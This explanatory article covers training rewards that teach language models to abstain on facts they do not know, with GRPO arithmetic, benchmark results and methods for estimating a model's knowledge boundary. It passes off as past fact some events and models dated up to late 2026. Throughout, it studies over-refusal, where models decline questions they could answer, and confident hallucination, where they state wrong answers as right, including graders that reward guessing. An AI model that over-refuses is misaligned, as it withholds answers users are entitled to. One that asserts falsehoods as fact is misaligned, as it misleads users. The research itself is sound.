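# Knowledge-boundary rewards: training language models to recognise what they do not know

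## What it means for a model to know an answer, and why training rewards guessing

A knowledge-boundary reward is a rule for training language models that scores the reply "I don't know" differently depending on whether the model could have answered the question correctly. Researchers design these rewards to discourage models from confidently stating falsehoods and from declining questions they could have answered. The approach depends on an estimate of what the model knows, which is hard to get and can go out of date because training changes the model.

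In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the large language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. Each time, they asked for a date only if the model knew it. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

The question tests parametric knowledge, which is what a model can recall from its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without looking anything up. All three replies were hallucinations, here meaning wrong answers given as if they were right. The instruction had invited an abstention, such as "I don't know", which would have been the best available reply for an obscure birthday. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, so abstaining would not be the best reply to that question. Abstaining on a question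 that the model can answer correctly is called over-refusal.

The three dates also differ from one another. A language model picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same question can produce different replies. Whether a model "knows" a date therefore depends on how probable the right date is, and any definition of knowing needs a threshold for that probability.

### Where the boundary lies

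The knowledge boundary is the line between the questions a given model can answer correctly from what it has learned and the questions it cannot. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, gave it a formal definition. Take a fact, and let Q be the set of all the ways to phrase a question about it. Let P(a | q) be the probability that the model gives the right answer a to the phrasing q, and choose a threshold ε above 0.5. There are then three cases:

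- The model knows the fact under every phrasing: P(a | q) > ε for all q in Q.
- The model knows it under no phrasing: P(a | q) < ε for all q in Q.
- The model knows it under some phrasings and not under others.

A fact lies inside the boundary if at least one phrasing draws the right answer out of the model.

Models can answer many questions correctly under some phrasings but not others. Yin and colleagues tested LLaMA2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on PARAREL, a collection of facts that each come with several hand-written phrasings. With one phrasing picked at random, the model got 34% of the facts right. When they counted a fact as known if any of its phrasings worked, the figure rose to 55%. They then used an algorithm to search for the best prompt, adjusting the wording step by step to make the right answer more probable, with a penalty to keep the meaning close to the original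 question. This raised the figure to 71%. For GPT-2, an older and smaller model, the same three figures were 9%, 18% and 48%.

An optimised prompt might supply the answer itself, so Yin and colleagues ran the same search on COUNTERFACT, a set of false statements that no model should have learned as facts. The search got LLaMA2 to produce the false "answer" in 3.4% of cases, compared with 3.3% for ordinary paraphrases, so leakage explains very little of the gain. They also asked the model directly whether statements were true. LLaMA2 accepted at least one paraphrase for 44% of the true facts in PARAREL and 36% of the false statements in COUNTERFACT, which suggests that yes-or-no questions were a poor way to find the knowledge boundary, at least for small models of that generation.

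A survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), distinguishes what a test can observe from what a model's weights hold. The outward boundary contains the facts that the model gets right on every phrasing tested. The parametric boundary contains the facts that at least one possible phrasing would bring out. A test can directly measure only the outward boundary, because it tries a finite number of phrasings and the possible ones are practically endless. A single correct answer shows that a fact is inside the parametric boundary, unless the model guessed, but repeated failures can't show that a fact is outside it, because an untested phrasing might work.

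So when a training method labels a fact "unknown", it means that the model did not reliably give the right answer under the phrasings tried. This limitation matters less if the phrasing stays the same, because a user also asks in one particular phrasing and cares about the chance of a right answer to that question. It becomes a problem when a label from one phrasing is used to train the model on others. A single-phrasing test of LLaMA2 would mark about 66% of PARAREL's facts as unknown, and searching for better prompts cuts that to 29%.

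### How a score changes behaviour

Developers pretrain a language model to imitate a very large body of text, then adjust its behaviour in a second stage called post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, a grader scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable.

One widely used algorithm of this kind is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It samples a group of G replies to the same question and compares each reply with the rest of its group. If the replies score r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of reply i is

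A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

GRPO makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and replies with a negative advantage less probable. Some variants leave out the division.

Suppose a model gives four replies to a birthday question: one right date, two wrong dates and one "I don't know". A binary reward gives the wrong dates and "I don't know" the same value, below that of the right date. A ternary reward is highest for a correct answer, lower for abstaining and lowest for a wrong answer. The table shows each reply's reward, followed by its advantage, under a binary reward and two ternary rewards with different penalties L for a wrong answer.

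| Reply | Binary | Ternary, L = 1 | Ternary, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 1 → +1.73 | 1 → +1.51 | 1 → +1.21 |
| Wrong date (each of two) | 0 → −0.58 | −1 → −0.90 | −4 → −0.99 |
| "I don't know" | 0 → −0.58 | 0 → +0.30 | 0 → +0.77 |

Under the binary reward, an abstention and a wrong date both score 0, the lowest possible score, so they get the same advantage, which can never be positive. If the group contains a right date, GRPO makes both less probable by the same amount. If it contains none, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. With a ternary reward, the same "I don't know" scores above the group's average, so GRPO makes it more probable.

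### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, begin their argument earlier, in pretraining. They compare generating a true statement with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate as a judge, minus two corrections. One correction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong for each person. The other is small when the model is calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match the frequencies in the text it learned from.

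Such a judge does badly on birthdays, because no pattern connects a name with a date. Under the bound, the rate of false statements about arbitrary facts like these is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The bound does not make hallucination unavoidable in a finished product. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would be badly calibrated to human text. Post-training can move a model in that direction.

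Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training has not done so because of how models are graded. Most tests of language models award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Abstaining is then never the best choice, whatever the model believes, because it always scores 0, while some answer has a chance of scoring 1. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will therefore rank above the one that admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank an abstention below a fair reply that contained hallucinations.

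The paper's point about scoring is stronger than its claim that laboratories have trained their models to guess by chasing benchmark scores. The first follows from arithmetic, but the second is a historical claim, and the paper doesn't measure any laboratory's training. Its closest thing to evidence is a chart OpenAI published for GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. The history hardly matters to anyone who trains with a binary reward, though, because the scoring rule is then also the training signal.

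### The answer threshold

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a right answer earn +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, and let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. Answering then earns, on average,

p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is the better choice when p − L(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to

p > L / (1 + L).

This is the answer threshold, which engineers know as Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied when a machine that reads characters should reject an unclear one. With L = 1 the threshold is 1/2, and with L = 4 it is 4/5. If a model is right 60% of the time on some question, answering under L = 1 earns 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 on average, so the model should answer. Under L = 4 answering earns 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 on average, so the model should abstain. The binary reward is the case L = 0, where the threshold is zero and the model should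 always answer.

GRPO applies this threshold to each sampled group. In a group with k right and m wrong answers, an abstention scores above the average exactly when k < Lm, that is, when the share of answers that are right is below L/(1 + L). This test is noisy when groups are small. If a model is right 60% of the time and L = 1, a group of three answers and one abstention will have more wrong answers than right ones about 35% of the time. In those groups, GRPO reinforces the abstention even though the model should answer.

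Because GRPO only compares replies within a group, adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them all by a positive number changes nothing. The effect of the scores depends on where the score for abstaining falls between the scores for wrong and right answers. If a wrong answer scores 0 and a right answer scores 1, the score for abstaining equals the threshold, so giving "I don't know" a score of 0.8 has the same effect as L = 4.

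Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold and derive the penalty. They propose choosing a threshold t, setting the penalty at t/(1 − t), and stating both in the question, with an instruction to answer only above that level of confidence. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold lets a model adapt to each one, whereas no single model suits every unstated threshold unless it is always right. Training with one fixed, unstated L therefore gives the model a single tolerance for risk, although the appropriate tolerance differs between, for example, a hospital and a pub quiz.

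A uniform penalty like this doesn't require an estimate of the boundary. The trainer only has to check whether each answer is right, and the model learns from the rewards which questions it tends to get right. The weakness is that every abstention gets the same score, whether or not the model could have answered correctly.

A boundary-conditioned reward treats the two differently. It needs something the uniform penalty does without: an estimate, from outside the reply, of whether the model knows the answer. Trainers usually get one by sampling the model's answers and counting the right ones. Here is an illustrative version:

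| Reply | Estimate: model knows the answer | Estimate: model does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1 |
| "I don't know" | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 |
| Answer threshold | 25% | 75% |

When the estimate is good, the lower threshold discourages over-refusal on familiar questions and the higher one discourages guessing on unfamiliar ones. But if the model is right 60% of the time on a question mislabelled "unknown", the reward trains it to decline a question it usually gets right. If it is right 30% of the time on a question mislabelled "known", the reward trains it to guess. A uniform penalty with L = 1 would have favoured answering the first question and declining the second, without any label.

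### How deployed models do

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that subtracts points for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools, under an instruction to answer only if confident and to prefer abstaining over a wrong answer. The main score is

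100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions,

with partly correct answers and abstentions counting as zero. This is the ternary reward with L = 1, averaged and multiplied by 100, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. A program that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. The models scored low more because they abstained too little than because they lacked knowledge. All but one attempted at least 65% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but had a rate of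 26%. Knowing more answers and recognising when to abstain seem to be separate abilities. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* similarly reports that accuracy rises strongly with model size, while the hallucination rate shows no such link.

Scores have climbed fast since then. On the original questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 33 earlier in 2026, and the company's later standings put GPT-6 Astra first with 44. In October 2026 the company released a new version of the benchmark. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, leaves out those that had become too easy, and gives scores that are not comparable with the old ones.

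On the new questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard has Claude Fable 5.2 in first place, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference, about 12%, is the share of questions it answers wrongly, which is more than half of the roughly 21% it doesn't get right. Most of its lead comes from knowing more. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, are at the other extreme, with hallucination rates of about 4%. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported that their predecessor, Gemini 3 Flash, had a rate of 91% on the old questions. The question sets differ, but that is unlikely to account for so large a drop.

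Laboratories have published little about how they train for abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends changes to benchmarks but does not specify a training reward. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, lists reducing hallucinations among the core aims of that model's training. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, on factual questions without lookup, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, resulting in a slightly lower net score. If that net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, slightly fewer than 50% of the additional answers were right, which is just below the accuracy at which answering scores the same as abstaining.

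Benchmarks have moved part of the way towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for. The Artificial Analysis composite index of general ability now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions in the same index, still gives credit only for right answers.

Even a test that penalises errors does not show whether a model declined questions it could have answered. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original questions, at 1%, but a model can achieve that by declining nearly everything. The two Gemini 4 models raise the same question at a much higher level of performance. Neither has one of the top three scores, the lowest of which is 64. Since they give so few wrong answers, they can be getting at most about two-thirds of the questions right, and they abstain or answer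 only in part on nearly all the rest. Some of those abstentions may be over-refusals, which AA-Omniscience cannot detect because it records only one reply to each question and does not separately measure what the model could have answered.

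## Measuring what five models know across 791,060 facts

A tester needs more than one reply to each question to tell an over-refusal from a justified abstention. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) collected eight replies to each of about 1.58 million questions from each of five models. They did not retrain the models, but they measured how reliable such estimates of what a model knows are, and a boundary-conditioned reward relies on the same kind of estimate.

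### The facts and the labels

The facts concern Arab culture and come from the July 2025 version of Arabic Wikipedia. Aijaz and colleagues chose them as a hard case because models see little about such subjects in training. GLM-5.2, an open model that they excluded from the test, turned 791,060 facts into questions. It wrote each question in both Arabic and English, without translating one from the other.

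Anyone can download and run the five models: Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B from Google, Qwen3.6-35B from Alibaba and gpt-oss-120B from OpenAI. The number before the B in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. Qwen3.6 and gpt-oss wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the other three answered directly.

Each model answered each question eight times at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature sets how random the replies are, and at 0 a model always picks the most probable next word. The share of right answers then decided the label:

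- Known: at least 75% right, which means six to eight of eight.
- Weak: at least 25% but less than 75%, or two to five of eight.
- Unknown: less than 25%, or at most one of eight.

The labels are based on SliCK, a scheme that Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They prompted Google's PaLM 2-S with each question ten times, using a different set of worked examples each time. For each prompt, they collected one answer at temperature 0 and 16 randomly sampled answers, making 170 in all. A fact was "HighlyKnown" if the temperature-0 answer was always right, "MaybeKnown" if it was only sometimes right, "WeaklyKnown" if only randomly sampled answers were right, and "Unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong.

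SliCK does not use the newer scheme's 75% and 25% cut-offs. Under SliCK, a single right answer in 170 kept a fact out of the "Unknown" category, whereas a fact answered correctly one time in eight still counts as unknown under the newer scheme. The 36% of facts classed as unknown to PaLM 2-S under SliCK is therefore not comparable with the figures below.

### Most of the facts were unknown

Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and the language. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest unknown share, in Arabic, and gpt-oss-120B had the lowest, in English. In Arabic, the larger Gemma-4-31B had a known share of 12.9%, about twice that of Gemma-4-12B, but its unknown share was still 83%. Even among the most popular tenth of the facts, judged by page views, the unknown share was at least 58% for every model.

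These shares are probably somewhat too high because the grading program sometimes rejected right answers. It searched each reply for the right answer or an accepted variant. Variants matter a great deal for names that move between alphabets. In a pilot with 200 facts, the number graded as known in English rose from 6 to 30 when Aijaz and colleagues added alternative names, with no change to the model. They later had other language models regrade a sample of the replies by meaning. In results weighted to match the whole bank, the program disagreed with these judges on 4.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 13.4% of gpt-oss-120B's. Most disagreements were right answers that the program had rejected. Extra samples are unlikely to fix this, since a model that spells a name in an unlisted way will probably do so in all eight replies.

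The models knew more of the facts in English than in Arabic, even though the facts came from Arabic articles. They were also less likely to say "I don't know" in English. Llama-3.1-8B said it at least once in eight replies for 51.5% of the facts it didn't know in Arabic, but for only 5.0% of those it didn't know in English. The other four models showed a similar gap, though both rates were very low for the Gemma models. How often a model already says "I don't know" is therefore a poor guide to what it knows.

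### How much the models have in common

Aijaz and colleagues compared the models' lists of known and unknown facts using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of facts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Between models from different families, the unknown lists overlapped by 0.75 to 0.91 and the known lists by only 0.16 to 0.61. The paper takes its title from this difference.

Much of that contrast arises because the unknown lists are longer than the known lists. Suppose two models each know 15 facts out of 100 and have 8 of those in common. Together they know 22 facts, so their known lists overlap by 8/22, or 0.36. There are 78 facts that neither knows and 92 that at least one doesn't know, so their unknown lists overlap by 78/92, or 0.85. Relative to chance, the known lists overlap more than the unknown lists. Aijaz and colleagues report that the known lists overlapped 5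 to 12 times as much as unrelated lists of the same lengths would, and the unknown lists only 1.1 to 1.6 times as much.

The models' knowledge differs by more than measurement noise, though. When Gemma-4-12B answered a sample of the questions again, its new list of known facts overlapped with its old one by 0.87, well above the overlap between any two model families.

The overlap suggests that one model's labels could be reused for another as a shortcut. A fact unknown to one model was unknown to a model from another family 76% to 99% of the time, which is 4 to 22 percentage points better than calling every fact unknown. A reward built on reused labels would teach over-refusal on facts that the second model knows and the first does not.

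### What reasoning adds

Aijaz and colleagues ran Gemma-4-12B over the whole bank a second time with reasoning on. The share of known facts rose from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. With gpt-oss-120B, they varied the amount of reasoning on a subset of 150,001 facts. Increasing it from about 70 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply to about 360 raised the known share in Arabic from 11.5% to 14.6%. A further increase to about 1,400 tokens raised the Arabic share only to 16.1%, and the English share fell slightly. The figures for the longest setting are also somewhat too high because they exclude about 16% of the records, in which too many replies ran out of space before reaching an answer.

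*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) is much more positive, finding that reasoning substantially expands what models can recall, even on simple questions that need no chain of logic. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a small gain in points can be a large relative gain when a model starts with very few known facts. Gemma-4-12B's gain of 2.5 points in Arabic, for example, amounts to 38% more known facts.

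For anyone labelling which facts a model knows, whether the model reasons before answering matters more than the size of the gain from reasoning. Aijaz and colleagues found that Gemma-4-12B's lists of unknown facts in Arabic with and without reasoning overlapped by 0.85, compared with 0.98 when they repeated the measurement in the same mode. Some labels based on a model's direct answers will therefore be wrong when the same model reasons first.

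### The counting rule decides the label

Suppose a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly each time. The chance of at least one right answer in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the chance of at least six in eight is the sum of the binomial probabilities for six, seven and eight. The table applies four rules to the same facts.

| Chance of a right answer, p | Any of 8 right | Any of 256 right | At least 6 of 8 ("known") | At most 1 of 8 ("unknown") |
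|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 92% | about 0 | 99.7% |
| 5% | 34% | over 99.99% | about 0 | 94% |
| 25% | 90% | about 100% | 0.4% | 37% |
| 50% | 99.6% | about 100% | 14% | 4% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | about 100% | 55% | 0.1% |
| 90% | about 100% | about 100% | 96% | about 0 |

A fact that the model gets right 5% of the time counts as known about a third of the time under "any of 8", almost always under "any of 256", and about once in 2.5 million times under "at least 6 of 8". The row for 25% also applies to a blind guess among four options, which passes "any of 8" nine times out of ten. Under the rule that Aijaz and colleagues use, such a guess almost never counts as known, but it gets the label "weak" 63% of the time.

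All these rules, or close variants of them, are in use. *TruthRL* (2025) draws 256 replies and treats a question as outside the model's knowledge only if none is right. KARL, a training method from 2026, checks whether any reply in the current group is right. *BeHonest* (2024), a test of honesty, counts a fact as known if the model's standard answer is right or if more than a quarter of 20 further tries are right.

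Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Pass@k* to the "any" rule in tests of mathematical reasoning, where researchers often report the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. As k grows, the chance of solving a problem at least once approaches 100%, provided each try has some chance of success. On one set of probability problems, whose answers took only 30 different values, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model "solved" every problem when given 8,192 tries. Dragoi and colleagues propose setting several thresholds for the share of tries that must succeed, and reporting how many problems meet each one.

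The labelling rule determines where the boundary falls. "Any of 8" has an even chance of labelling a question "known" when p, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, is about 8%. That point is about 0.3% for "any of 256" and about 68% for "at least 6 of 8". By comparison, the answer threshold is 50% when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one. A trainer who labels with "any of 256" and then punishes abstention on every "known" question will punish it on some questions that the model gets wrong 99 times in 100.

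An "any" rule with many samples gives a trustworthy "unknown" label, although its "known" label is nearly meaningless. A model that has missed a question 170 or 256 times will almost certainly miss it again. Gekhman and colleagues checked this for SliCK by training PaLM 2-S further on other questions and then testing it on the ones in the "Unknown" category. It never got more than 3.2% of them right. With fewer than ten sets of worked examples, more answerable questions ended up in that category.

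With only eight samples per fact, no cut-off can make the labels stable in the middle of the range. A fact that the model gets right 70% of the time is labelled known in 55% of measurements and weak in nearly all the rest. In the retest of Gemma-4-12B, on 5,004 facts with eight new replies each, the label stayed the same for 98.9% of unknown facts and 93.3% of known ones, but for only 59.6% of weak ones. Outright reversals were very rare, with one unknown fact in 1,814 becoming known.

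Some researchers avoid the problem by discarding partly known facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applies SliCK and keeps only the "HighlyKnown" and "Unknown" facts. This makes the experiment clean, but a trainer who does the same removes the questions on which it is hardest to choose between answering and abstaining.

### What the labels cost

The experiments took about 9,950 chip-hours in total on H100s, Nvidia processors made for AI. Mapping Llama-3.1-8B took about 56 chip-hours, while each of the two reasoning models took 2,000 to 2,800.

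To see whether fewer replies would suffice, Aijaz and colleagues checked how well smaller samples reproduce the labels from eight replies. If a single reply was wrong, the full label was "unknown" 91% to 97% of the time. Among facts that were known or weak, however, one reply gave the same label as eight only 57% to 79% of the time, and it took four replies to reach 88% to 94%. One reason is that a single reply is either 0% or 100% right, so it can never produce the label "weak". The figures also slightly overstate the agreement, because the smaller samples were drawn from the same eight replies that had set the labels.

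They recommend taking one reply to every question, and taking more only where that reply is correct. This would cut computing time to between a half and a third for the reasoning models, and from 39 hours to about 7 on an eight-chip machine for Gemma-4-12B.

Making this saving means losing more known facts than the 91% to 97% range suggests. About 71% of the facts across the two languages were unknown to gpt-oss-120B, and checking a single reply catches 99% of those. If 91% of the flags are correct, the false ones amount to about 7% of the bank, or roughly a quarter of the facts the model knew at least weakly. Under the plan, those facts go straight onto the unknown list and are not checked again.

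A simulation in the same paper suggests how much good labels could help. Gemma-4-12B, answering every Arabic question directly, was right on 8.5% and wrong on 90.3%. If it answered only when a separate trial reply had been right, it would be right on 6.9% of the questions and wrong on 1.6%. Checking the trial reply requires the answer key, which is available during training but not in deployment. Even with the key, this method loses nearly a fifth of the right answers.

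### Unknown facts may still be in the weights

Aijaz and colleagues argue that the unknown facts are mostly missing from the models, rather than stored but hard to retrieve. Their main evidence is that for 91% to 98% of the unknown facts, none of the eight replies was correct. But a model with a 1% chance of recalling a fact in each reply would also miss it in all eight 92% of the time, and each question had only one wording per language.

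In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage more directly. They gave a model the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact and had it supply the missing name or date, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question at the end. They counted the fact as stored if most of eight attempts at either task were right. To count as known, the fact had to pass a harder test without the passage, in which most replies to each of four questions had to be right. The questions asked about the fact in both directions, with two wordings for each. For example, one direction asks where the band Oasis first played, and the other asks which band first played at that club.

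Strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts by this measure, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. When models built for reasoning used it, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, and far fewer of the facts they had not stored.

A passage can help a model guess a fact as well as remember it, although Calderon and colleagues tried to screen out guessable facts. Their results don't contradict the Arabic map. Smaller models stored much less. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. The models in the map are closer in size to these models than to frontier models, and the map's facts are more obscure. Many of those facts may really be absent, but eight wrong replies cannot show which ones are.

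Even a thousand sampled answers can miss something a model knows. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small models, and on 56% of the questions every answer was wrong. They then added the right answer to the candidates and scored them all with a classifier that used the model's internal activations. On 9% of the questions, the right answer scored highest even though the model had never produced it.

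This matters less for a reward than for a theory of memory. If the model doesn't produce the correct answer in 1,000 tries, it can't earn a reward for it, and abstaining is the better reply. That can change if switching to reasoning, or the training itself, lets the model produce the answer.

### Measuring the spread of answers

Counting right answers requires an answer key. An alternative that does without one is to measure how much the answers vary, on the assumption that a model which knows a fact will keep giving the same answer. The usual measure is entropy. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, then

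H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Eight identical answers give an entropy of 0, and eight different ones give log 8, or about 2.1. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) uses a version called semantic entropy, which first groups the answers by meaning, so that "NYC" and "New York City" count as one.

*Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) uses entropy to search for the boundary instead of testing a fixed list of facts. One model, GLM-4-9B, writes the questions, and a smaller one answers them. The method computes each reply's entropy from the probabilities the answering model gave to its words, so it needs only one reply per question. The questioner's reward is the size of the change in entropy from one reply to the next, which encourages it to find questions where the answering model's certainty shifts abruptly. Wang and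 Lu class a question as inside the boundary if the entropy is 40 or less and outside if it is 170 or more. Only about 20% of more than 2,000 replies fell in between.

The clean gap may have little to do with knowledge. Wang and Lu's examples of questions inside the boundary have short answers, such as which treaty ended the Russo-Persian War. One example outside it, with an entropy of 211, is "Are there limits to human creativity?" That question has no factual answer, and a reply can begin in countless ways. The score of 211 is also presumably a sum of entropies along the reply, since the entropy of a single word choice from a vocabulary of 65,000 words cannot exceed about 16 bits. Long replies would therefore score high regardless of what the model knows. Wang and Lu also label the questions they generate by entropy only, without checking whether the confident answers are right.

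They did test entropy separately on three sets of questions that people had sorted into answerable and unanswerable. It scored 67 to 70 out of 100, averaged over the two kinds, while the best of the other confidence measures scored 62 to 63. That is a modest but real advantage. However, an unanswerable question is different from one whose answer a particular model doesn't know.

Entropy's more basic weakness is that it can't detect a mistake the model makes every time. When Gekhman and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S for the capital of Toledo District, which is in Belize, it sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan, the capital of Belize. Had it said Belmopan every time, the entropy would have been 0. Such errors are common. *HACK* (2025) found that when models gave wrong answers about facts they demonstrably knew, 9% to 43% of those answers came with high certainty,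 depending on the model and the measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found more confident errors at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, which makes sense because a lower temperature makes answers more alike without making them better.

So a trainer who has an answer key should use it. In *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide between answering directly and calling a tool such as a calculator. Estimates based on right answers led to better decisions than estimates based on agreement. High entropy is still useful when there is no answer key, because it can show that a model is unsure what to say.

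### Reading the model's internal state

The estimate that takes the least compute doesn't require the model to reply. As a model reads a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and a high total means "known". Researchers find the weights using questions they have already labelled, usually by counting right answers, so any errors in the counting carry over to the probe.

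Aijaz and colleagues trained probes on 5,000 facts for each of three models, reading the hidden state just before the first word of the answer. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen known fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Probes on the best layer reached 0.95 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 in Gemma-4-31B. Predicting from question length or subject popularity gave 0.60 at most, so the probes had picked up more than these two cues.

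This task was easier than labelling the full bank. The 5,000 facts were half known and half unknown, with no weak facts and no unknown facts that had even one right answer. In the full bank, unknown facts far outnumber known ones. If 90% of facts are unknown and a probe correctly labels 90% of each kind, half the facts it labels known will be unknown.

Other work suggests that the signal is general. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia questions in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the same probes predicted correct answers on other sets of factual questions. But a probe that seems to detect knowledge of a fact may be detecting familiarity with its subject. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a person or thing had appeared in a model's training text, and these worked best just before the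 middle layer.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the best evidence for that reading. They divided wrong answers into two kinds. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may say she was born in Portland, a plausible city. If it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is drawing on a strong association between the two names. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. They called an error "associated" if this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average right answer.

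Probes on Llama-3-8B separated right answers from unassociated errors with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.69. The probability the model gave its own answer separated associated errors from right answers no better than chance, and the model's output had low entropy in both cases. Both ways of estimating correctness without an answer key therefore fail on the same errors. Some of the resemblance between associated errors and right answers comes from the sorting method, which classes errors as associated when they depend heavily on the subject. However, Cheang and colleagues found the same resemblance when they disturbed other parts of the computation.

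Hidden states do carry some information about truth. In *Inside-Out*, a classifier trained on them ranked answers better than any method based on the model's output probabilities. But its input included each candidate answer along with the question, whereas the probes in the Arabic map used only the question.

Associated errors are more common on well-known subjects. They made up 14% of Llama-3-8B's answers about the most popular group of subjects and 1% of its answers about the least popular. A set of obscure facts is therefore close to the best case for a probe, and a probe that reaches an AUC of 0.95 there may not do as well on the questions people usually ask.

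The same division appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to decline questions. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors and 1,000 correct answers it was meant to keep, the model declined 82% of new questions on which it had made unassociated errors, but only 28% of those on which it had made associated errors. It declined questions it had previously answered correctly at about the same rate, 29.5%. When trained on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of the questions with associated errors.

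## TruthRL: rewards based on labels made before training

The simplest way to use an estimate of what a model knows is to make it before training and never update it. In *TruthRL*, Zhepei Wei and colleagues, mostly at Meta, built labels from this kind of estimate into a reward and compared it with the same reward without labels. The reward without labels did slightly better, and the arithmetic of GRPO largely explains why.

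### The plain reward

TruthRL's basic reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the answer threshold is 50%. Wei and colleagues compared it with a binary reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They used GRPO in both cases and divided each advantage by the group's standard deviation.

TruthRL trained models on questions from CRAG, a benchmark for models that look things up. It tested them on CRAG and three other sets: NaturalQuestions, which contains real Google queries, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The models were tested both from their weights alone and with web pages or Wikipedia passages supplied by a retrieval system. The main experiments used Meta's Llama3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, with a prompt instructing them to answer "I don't know" if they were uncertain.

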